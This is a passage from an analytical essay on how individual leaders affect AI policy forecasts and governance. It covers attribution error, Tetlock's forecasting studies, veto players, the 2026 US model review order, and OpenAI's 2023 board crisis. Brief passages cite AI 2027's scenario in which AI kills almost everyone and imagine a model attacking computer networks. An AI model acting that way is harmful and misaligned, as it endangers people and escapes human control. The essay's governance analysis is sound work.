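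Another problem is deciding what counts as a correct prediction. Ronald Reagan is among the ten most risk-accepting leaders since 1870 on Stam's index, and John F. Kennedy also scores high, but neither fought a major war as president. In Virginia Magazine's *Fight or Flight*, Stam answers that Reagan took his risk by offering Mikhail Gorbachev nuclear disarmament. He says much the same about José Figueres Ferrer, the Costa Rican president who abolished his country's army. If both starting a war and disbanding an army confirm that a leader accepts risk, the index is of little use for forecasting either. Serwer (2016), in *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*, found the book persuasive overall but objected that it neglects psychologists' work on how people perceive risk. Figueres, for example, may have thought keeping an army was riskier than abolishing it.

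For AI policy, the most useful biographical facts are probably those most closely related to the decision. Krcmaric and colleagues describe research in which lawyers in American legislatures voted differently from their colleagues on lawsuits but not on other subjects, and central bankers from the financial sector were more averse to inflation. By analogy, a career in technology investment may help forecasters predict an official's view of AI regulation but be of very little use in predicting their view of Taiwan. For forecasting, it doesn't matter whether the career shaped the official's opinion or they chose the career because of it.

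Officials' statements about an issue are better evidence of what they will decide than their careers are, provided they make the final decision. Howard Lutnick's testimony at his confirmation hearing was a poor guide to the H20 decision because the decision was Trump's.

### Character and circumstance

People tend to explain behaviour by character even when they know that circumstances dictated it. The psychologist Lee Ross named this the fundamental attribution error in 1977. In the best-known experiment, from 1967, Edward Jones and Victor Harris asked students to read essays for or against Fidel Castro and rate the writers' true opinions of him from 10 (least favourable) to 70 (most favourable). When students believed the writers had chosen their side, they rated the pro-Castro writers about 60 and the anti-Castro writers about 17. When students knew the writers had been assigned a side,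 the ratings were still about 44 and 23.

In a forecast, this error sets the q values too far apart. If the true chances in the earlier example were 20% for the minister and 30% for the successor, the forecast after the scandal should have been 28%, not 42%. Someone who blamed Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047 entirely on his ties to Silicon Valley would have expected New York's similar bill to survive intact, but Governor Kathy Hochul weakened it.

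Looking only at circumstances can be just as misleading. In the mid-1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts what would happen in the Soviet Union. Many conservatives thought the system would keep producing rigid leaders, and many liberals thought Reagan's toughness would strengthen the hardliners. Neither group expected Gorbachev's reforms. Afterwards both explained the reforms easily, with conservatives pointing to American pressure and liberals to the failures of the Soviet economy.

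Tetlock went on to collect tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they did only slightly better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Experts who combined several explanations and doubted all of them did better than those who explained everything by one big idea, who did worst, especially on long-range questions in their own field. The claims that personalities decide outcomes and that structure decides them are both big ideas of the kind the worst forecasters relied on.

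In later forecasting tournaments, Tetlock and his colleagues found a small group of consistently good forecasters, who usually started with how often similar events had happened and then adjusted in small steps for the details of the case. For a chip licence, that means starting with how often governments approve such requests, and only then considering personal relationships. In an experiment published in 1985, Tetlock also found that people made the attribution error less often if they were told before reading the evidence that they would have to justify their conclusions, but that telling them afterwards did not help.

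### Named people in AI forecasts

Well-known AI scenarios contain surprisingly little about actual office-holders. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published five months before the 2024 election, predicted that the US government would run its own project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He expected the pressure of events to bring this about, and his argument depends little on who is president.

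*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gives individuals a larger role but does not name them. The story splits into two endings when a small committee of officials from the government and OpenBrain, the fictional leading company, decides whether to slow down AI development. In one ending, AI kills almost everyone. The split implies that a few people could decide whether most of humanity survives. But because the committee members are fictional, a reader can't update the forecast when a real company replaces its chief executive or a real president appoints a new adviser.

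Leaving out names makes sense in a story meant to last several years, and it avoids accusing real people of things they have not done. A quantitative forecast could also leave out names by describing types of office-holder, such as a president who distrusts AI companies and one who does not, and giving each a probability.

Prediction markets include bets on individual leaders. In November 2023, for example, traders on Polymarket bet on whether Sam Altman would return as chief executive of OpenAI. Such bets are easy to score. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

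Forecasters can also score questions about the disputes of 2025 and 2026 if the wording is precise, though the events show how easily the wording could go wrong.

| Loose question | Why people could dispute the answer | Question that can be scored |
|---|---|---|
| Will Nvidia sell H20s to China again in 2025? | Nvidia announced licences in July and officials began issuing them in August, but sales stayed tiny | Will Nvidia report at least $1 billion of H20 sales to China for the second half of the year? |
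| Will Jensen Huang lose his job in 2026? | He resigned on 12 November and the board reinstated him on the 23rd | Will Huang be Nvidia's chief executive on 31 December? |
| Will the Pentagon's label on Anthropic survive in court? | Hegseth used two laws, and two courts reached opposite results | Will either designation be legally in force on 31 December? |

One good score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose each event has an 80% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 80% while another always says 60%. The worse forecaster will still score better on about one question in five. It would take about 64 independent questions for the better forecaster's expected lead to reach twice its standard error. There have not been 64 independent disputes between AI companies and the US government, so a forecaster who correctly predicted the Anthropic label may have been lucky.

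No market can directly settle whether Huang's friendship with Trump caused the H200 approval, because that depends on what would have happened without it. Conditional markets come closer by letting traders bet on a policy under each of two possible presidents and refunding the bets on the one who loses. But if the price is 20% under one candidate and 50% under the other, the 30-point gap is not necessarily a leader effect. Traders may expect the second candidate to win only if there is an AI disaster first, and a disaster would lead to stricter rules under either president. Forecasters can use the prices directly as q, but only cautiously as evidence of how much a leader matters.

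### Days, terms and decades

Over days to months, the office-holder is almost certain to stay, so forecasters should spend nearly all their effort estimating q. Leaders' identities deserve the most weight over this period, particularly when one person can decide alone. A forecaster should find out who has final say, what that person has done on the same issue, and whether a deadline will force a decision. Reports of a friendly meeting should move the estimate only slightly.

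Forecasting each step separately also helps. If Washington has a 60% chance of approving a chip and Beijing would then have a 30% chance of letting companies buy it in quantity, the chance of large sales is 18%. In 2025 many people followed Washington's decisions closely but didn't follow Beijing's closely enough.

For a forecast covering one term of office, the forecaster needs probabilities for who will be in charge, starting from ordinary rates of turnover. Roughly one in ten large American companies changes its chief executive each year. An average American man of Trump's age, 80, has about a 6% chance of dying within a year, though presidents get better medical care than most people.

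The closing date can matter more than anything known about the candidates. Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029. Suppose there is a 10% chance that he will revoke one of his own AI orders before then. If he does not, a successor from the other party might have a 60% chance of revoking it by the end of 2029, and one from his own party 15%. With each party equally likely to win, the forecast for the end of 2029 is:

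0.10 + 0.90 × (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.44

For the end of 2028 it is only 10%. Such reversals can happen quickly, as when Trump revoked Joe Biden's main AI order on the day he returned to office.

By December 2036, at least two more US presidential terms will have begun, and most of today's ministers and many chief executives will have left their posts. Forecasts a decade ahead should therefore rely mainly on technology, costs, rivalry between states and the rules that limit any office-holder. Uncertainty about who will be in charge should widen the range of the forecast without moving its centre much.

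Some of successive leaders' influence will cancel out. If each president makes policy one unit stricter or looser than average, and three unrelated presidents serve equally long, average policy over the whole period will typically be off by about 0.6 units. Forecasters' errors about technology may be much larger than their errors about people. In a 2022 tournament that Tetlock helped to run, skilled forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

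### When an early choice lasts

The rule for forecasts a decade ahead assumes that later leaders can undo what earlier ones did. If they can't, one person's choice in 2027 could affect the world in 2036 more than anything the next two presidents do.

A simple game shows how this can happen. An urn starts with one red and one white ball, and a player repeatedly draws one at random and returns it with another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the expected long-run share of red balls is two-thirds, and if it is white, one-third. Once the urn holds 100 balls, the colour of the next draw makes a difference of only about one percentage point. The economist Brian Arthur used models like this to explain how one technology can beat another through early luck.

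AI policy has some of these features. Companies build data centres where early rules favour them, then lobby to keep those rules. New York copied California's SB 53, and each additional state that copies it makes the text more attractive to the next. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

But many personal decisions about AI have not lasted. The Biden administration issued worldwide limits on AI chip exports in January 2025, and four months later the Trump administration announced it would withdraw them. The H20 ban lasted about three months. Anyone who claims a decision will last should therefore be able to say what would stop the next office-holder from reversing it.

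A forecaster can include lock-in as one more step, the chance that a policy becomes irreversible. Suppose the choice of president changes the chance of a policy being adopted by 40 percentage points. Suppose also that the policy, if adopted, has a 20% chance of becoming irreversible, and that if it does, it changes the chance of a particular outcome in 2036 by 50 points. If the policy has no lasting effect otherwise, the choice of president changes the chance of that outcome by 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 4 points.

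An effect of 4 points would hardly be worth including in a forecast of a chip company's market share, but it would be very large in a forecast of the chance of a catastrophe. The 20% is the most debatable of these numbers. Someone who expects AI to take over most AI research within the current presidential term might put it at 60%, because the companies and countries ahead at that point could be hard to catch. The president's effect on 2036 would then be 12 points.

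## How can rules be made to depend less on who holds office?

Lawmakers can make outcomes depend less on who holds an office by changing its powers, for example by requiring a second person's consent or letting a court reverse a decision. Such constraints limit the harm a reckless or vindictive leader can do, but they also limit the good an exceptional leader can do and slow the response to an emergency.

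Suppose one leader in ten would use a power to do 100 units of harm, one in ten would use it to do 60 units of good, and the rest would make ordinary decisions. A constraint that stops four-fifths of the unusual decisions, good and bad alike, prevents 8 units of expected harm and gives up 4.8 units of expected good. It is worth having if the delay it causes does less than 3.2 units of harm. If the worst leaders could do only 50 units of harm, the constraint would prevent only 4 units of expected harm, so it would be a bad idea even if it caused no delay.

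Rules should constrain leaders more when a bad decision could be catastrophic or impossible to undo, and leave them more discretion when delay is harmful and mistakes are easy to correct. Weak screening of leaders isn't enough reason to favor either approach, because on Mukunda's theory it lets through more unusually good leaders as well as more unusually bad ones.

The effect of requiring several bodies to agree also depends on what happens when they don't. If five bodies must consent before a government can halt a dangerous AI model, any one of them can keep the model running by refusing. Requiring the same five to consent before the military lets AI launch a weapon allows any one of them to prevent the launch.

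### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis gave the standard account of shared consent in *Veto Players* (2002). A policy changes only if every veto player, meaning anyone whose consent is required, prefers the new version to the current one. Change becomes less likely as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences diverge.

Suppose the strictness of AI law runs from 0 to 10, the current law is at 2, and each player accepts any law closer to their ideal than the current one. The House wants 8 and the Senate 7, so both would accept anything stricter than 2. The president wants 3 and would accept nothing above 4. Any new law must therefore fall between 2 and 4. Electing a House that wants 5 would leave that range unchanged, but electing a president who wants 7 would allow much stricter laws. Extra veto players thus make the law depend less on most of the people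 involved, but heavily on whoever is most reluctant to change it.

A new veto player adds no constraint if the existing ones would already block everything the new one would, which Tsebelis calls absorption. Ten officials who must all approve a decision may amount to a single veto player if the president can dismiss any of them.

Tsebelis also expected that when legislators can't agree, courts and officials gain power because nobody can pass a law to overrule them. That fits American AI policy, where presidents have relied on executive orders. To limit a president's discretion over chips or models, a rule has to require a second party's consent to the president's own decision. Adding obstacles to passing laws would increase that discretion.

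### Written rules and private deals

Statutes can replace discretion by settling decisions in advance, but officials may not apply the law as written. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compared two World Bank surveys. In one, experts estimated how long the law required companies to spend on tasks such as getting a construction permit. In the other, managers reported how long those tasks had taken. The legal times were a poor guide to the reported times, which often varied widely among companies facing the same law in the same country.

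Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett concluded that strict but weakly enforced regulations create room for "deals", in which a company's treatment depends on who it is and what it does for officials. In an earlier paper on Africa, written with Gita Khun-Jush, they found that the gap between law and practice was wider where the formal burden was heavier. Slower job growth was also more strongly associated with unpredictable treatment than with average treatment. The countries studied were poorer and had weaker administrations, so the gap may be a different size in the United States.

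In 2024 the United States Congress passed a law banning the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the American business by 19 January 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. Trump, who credited TikTok with helping him win young voters, then told the Justice Department not to enforce it and kept extending the deadline, though the law allowed only one extension of up to 90 days. ByteDance gave up majority control of the American business in January 2026. The law probably caused the sale, but Trump decided when it happened and had a large say in who the buyers were.

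### Agencies, courts and disclosure

An independent agency moves decisions from politicians to officials with fixed terms and their own budget. Central banks are the best-studied example. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation without slower growth, though countries that dislike inflation may also be more willing to create such banks. Formal independence can fail to protect officials. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three governors of Turkey's central bank between July 2019 and March 2021, and inflation passed 80% in 2022.

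The American office that tests AI models is in a weaker position than a central bank. It belongs to the Commerce Department and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the office to report to it informally, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The office has also stopped publishing its research. A closer link to Trump may bring it more money and attention, as some people think, but its findings would then depend more on whether he wanted to hear them.

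Published criteria and written reasons help outsiders notice when officials treat similar companies differently. But companies can design products to fall just under a published threshold, as Nvidia did with the H20, and officials can write their reasons after deciding. The Pentagon completed its memo on Anthropic after announcing the punishment.

Courts can make officials explain their decisions and can sometimes reverse those decisions, but they work slowly and defer to the government on national security. Anthropic's two lawsuits had opposite results after about six months. Courts also need a decision to review, so there may be nothing to challenge if an official phones a company with a request and the company agrees.

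Governments can also disclose who met whom. The European Commission has published its commissioners' meetings with lobbyists since 2014. Such records don't limit anyone's discretion, but they let researchers compare companies that had access with companies that didn't, as Brown and Huang did with White House visitor logs. However, people can easily avoid disclosure. The New York Times reported in 2010 that Obama's staff met lobbyists at a coffee shop near the White House, where the meetings would not appear in the logs.

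### Government access to models before release

The framework that the United States adopted in 2026 for examining advanced AI models lacks most of these instruments, and so shows how they work together. Trump was due to sign an executive order in May but cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. According to Lawfare, phone calls from David Sacks, by then his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders reportedly led him to cancel. Twelve days later Trump signed a version that cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30. Companies would have lobbied any president for a shorter review, but few could have stopped a signing by phoning the president that day.

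The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process.

1. Security agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners".
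4. Developers and the government together select the partners that will get early access.

The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing, and that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October), calls the result a de facto licensing system. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress), he argues in full that no single step amounts to licensing, but that after the government had forced one company to withdraw its models, its request to another carried an implied threat. OpenAI then held back a general release until July, when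 Axios reported that the administration had given it "the green light."

Critics on the right reached the same conclusion as the Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as de facto involuntary licensing, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor much the same. The description seems right for the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, but it fits the rest of the industry less well. The framework officials completed in August excludes open models, and many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

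In some ways the arrangement gives companies less protection than a formal licence would. Just Security points out that the government could not lawfully have required a permit without a statute, and that courts would have stopped an attempt. A voluntary system avoids that obstacle. Export-control law is also a strained basis for restricting a model, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. The category that would have covered model weights was part of a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration abandoned in May 2025.

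The government has not published the framework. Axios reports that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" capabilities or a national security risk, and that various officials will carry out the review instead of a single office. Since all of them work for the president, Tsebelis's absorption rule suggests that their number adds little protection. In November the administration refused to release key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

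*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that secrecy helps large companies because only they have read the rules. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking for favouritism. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the officials who acted against Anthropic in June were pursuing their feud with the company and were not very worried about the model. Conner, though critical of Trump, allows that another administration might have done the same. If the government had published a threshold beforehand, people could at least ask whether Anthropic's models had crossed it.

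Some secrecy is reasonable, since attackers would learn from a published test what to look for and developers would learn what to train for. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the tests but sees none for hiding how the programme works. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) makes the same distinction and proposes most of the changes in the right-hand column below.

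| Question | The order and reported framework | A version less dependent on favour |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | The NSA director decides, using classified tests | Published categories of dangerous capability and a public screening threshold |
| How long can the review last? | Up to 30 days, with no stated consequence when they run out | A fixed start and end, then release unless an official invokes a named legal power |
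| Who gets early access? | About 100 organisations, with no published criteria | Published criteria that small companies and researchers can also meet |
| What if the developer disagrees? | No enforceable rights | Written reasons and an appeal to a different authority |
| What does the public learn? | Very little | Yearly figures on the number, length and results of reviews |

Automatic release after 30 days would stop officials from punishing a company by delaying its review. But it could release a dangerous model that an understaffed office had not finished testing. Allowing one extension, approved by an official outside the reviewing agency and explained to Congress, would reduce that risk. If the yearly figures named each developer, researchers could check whether companies facing the same rule had similar waits, as Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett did with construction permits.

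Only Congress could make such a version binding. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary system leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, and suggests that Congress consider whether to require testing before release.

The administration has preferred agreements with company leaders. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed voluntary safety standards (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers them a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions open. As of early November, the government had not said how it would check whether the companies were complying.

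Informal understandings also may not survive when officials leave. The order gives the national cyber director a part in the reviews, and in November 2026 the White House reportedly fired the director, Sean Cairncross (DiMolfetta (2026), in *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say*). Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief, was to run the office temporarily in addition to his intelligence and AI duties (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). A company that had reached an understanding with Cairncross would have to start again with Clayton, and then with the permanent director.

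### Who can overrule an AI company's chief executive?

AI companies have tried to constrain their own leaders, with mixed results. In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. Its directors were supposed to put the nonprofit's mission of making AI benefit humanity ahead of profit, and most of them owned no shares in the business. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

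More than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept Microsoft's job offer unless the board resigned. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Employees had been about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation, and the company's collapse would have cost many of them a fortune. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing power. When Altman returned, three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

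The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but the staff and Microsoft could defeat the decision by leaving the board in charge of a company with no employees. The board might have kept more support if it had given detailed reasons at the time. Six months after Altman returned, Helen Toner, who had been one of the directors, said that he had withheld information from the board and that it had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

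Outside officials had more success in limiting OpenAI's leaders. In December 2024 the company proposed a restructuring that would end the nonprofit's control. Investors wanted the change, and the Japanese company SoftBank could halve a planned $40 billion investment if OpenAI did not restructure. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware had legal power over the charity's assets, and after talks with them OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. In the restructuring completed that October, the nonprofit received about 26% of the business and the right to appoint and remove the business's directors. Nearly the same people sat on both boards, however, so the nonprofit may add little as a veto player.

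Anthropic gives some of this power to people with no financial stake in the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who hold a special class of shares that gave the trust the right to elect a growing number of directors, and eventually a majority. The trustees could therefore replace Amodei through the board, but a large enough majority of the other shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. The trust has not faced a public test like OpenAI's in 2023. If it tried to remove a popular chief executive, employees and investors could make the same threats as OpenAI's did.

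Staff and investors can therefore be more powerful than a board, but in 2023 they used that power to protect the chief executive. They restrain leaders mainly when a leader's plans conflict with their own interests or convictions. For example, Google employees opposed the company's military work in 2018. OpenAI had a contract term that let it cancel departing employees' shares if they criticised the company. It dropped the term in May 2024, after former employees revealed it and current ones protested. Staff will have less power if AI takes over more of their work, because their threats to resign will matter less.

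Cloud suppliers have power over a company only while it has no alternative. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2023, but OpenAI has since signed large contracts with Oracle and Amazon, among others. Governments can also override a board. Nvidia's directors, for example, took Jensen Huang back at Trump's urging.

### Personal channels in an emergency

The best argument for personal channels is that formal procedures can be too slow or too public in a crisis. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey if the Soviet Union kept the promise secret. If the president had first needed the consent of Congress or of Turkey, the offer might have leaked or failed. Dobrynin could take it seriously because Kennedy was the president's brother, whether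 or not the two men liked each other.

An AI emergency could move even faster. If a model began attacking computer networks, an official with its developer's mobile number might be able to get it switched off within minutes. A sensible law would allow that call and require a written record soon afterwards. Conner suggests Congress may need to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The restriction would expire unless somebody justified it.

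A standing technical channel between states can work even when their leaders are on bad terms. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose staff exchange notifications about missiles at any hour. When Russia suspended its last remaining nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches under an older agreement.

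The planned US-China channel for AI incidents still needs someone to answer it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The channel would be more reliable if technical staff used it every week for routine messages, because silence would then be unusual and refusing to answer would need an explicit order.

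### Leaders who remove the constraints

A leader who dislikes a constraint can often remove it, so constraints may work best on leaders already inclined to act as the constraints require. For example, any successor could revoke Trump's order on AI models as quickly as he revoked Biden's.

That objection is strong against executive orders and voluntary pledges, which one person can cancel, but weaker against statutes, because a president who ignores a statute risks losing in court and gives opponents a political issue. Trump's treatment of TikTok shows that a president will sometimes take that risk, particularly when few people have legal standing to sue and want to do so. A law on AI models could reduce the problem by giving developers and their customers an explicit right to sue.

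Leaders also have little obvious reason to accept such limits. Mark Ramseyer and Tom Ginsburg, who study courts, have argued that politicians support independent judges as insurance, because a party that expects to lose power wants someone to restrain its successors. AI rules could draw on the same motive by taking effect after the next presidential election. Neither party knows who will be president from 20 January 2029, so a law that took effect that day would be less likely to look like an attack on Trump or a favor to him. The main drawback is that officials would keep deciding case by case about increasingly capable models for more than two years.
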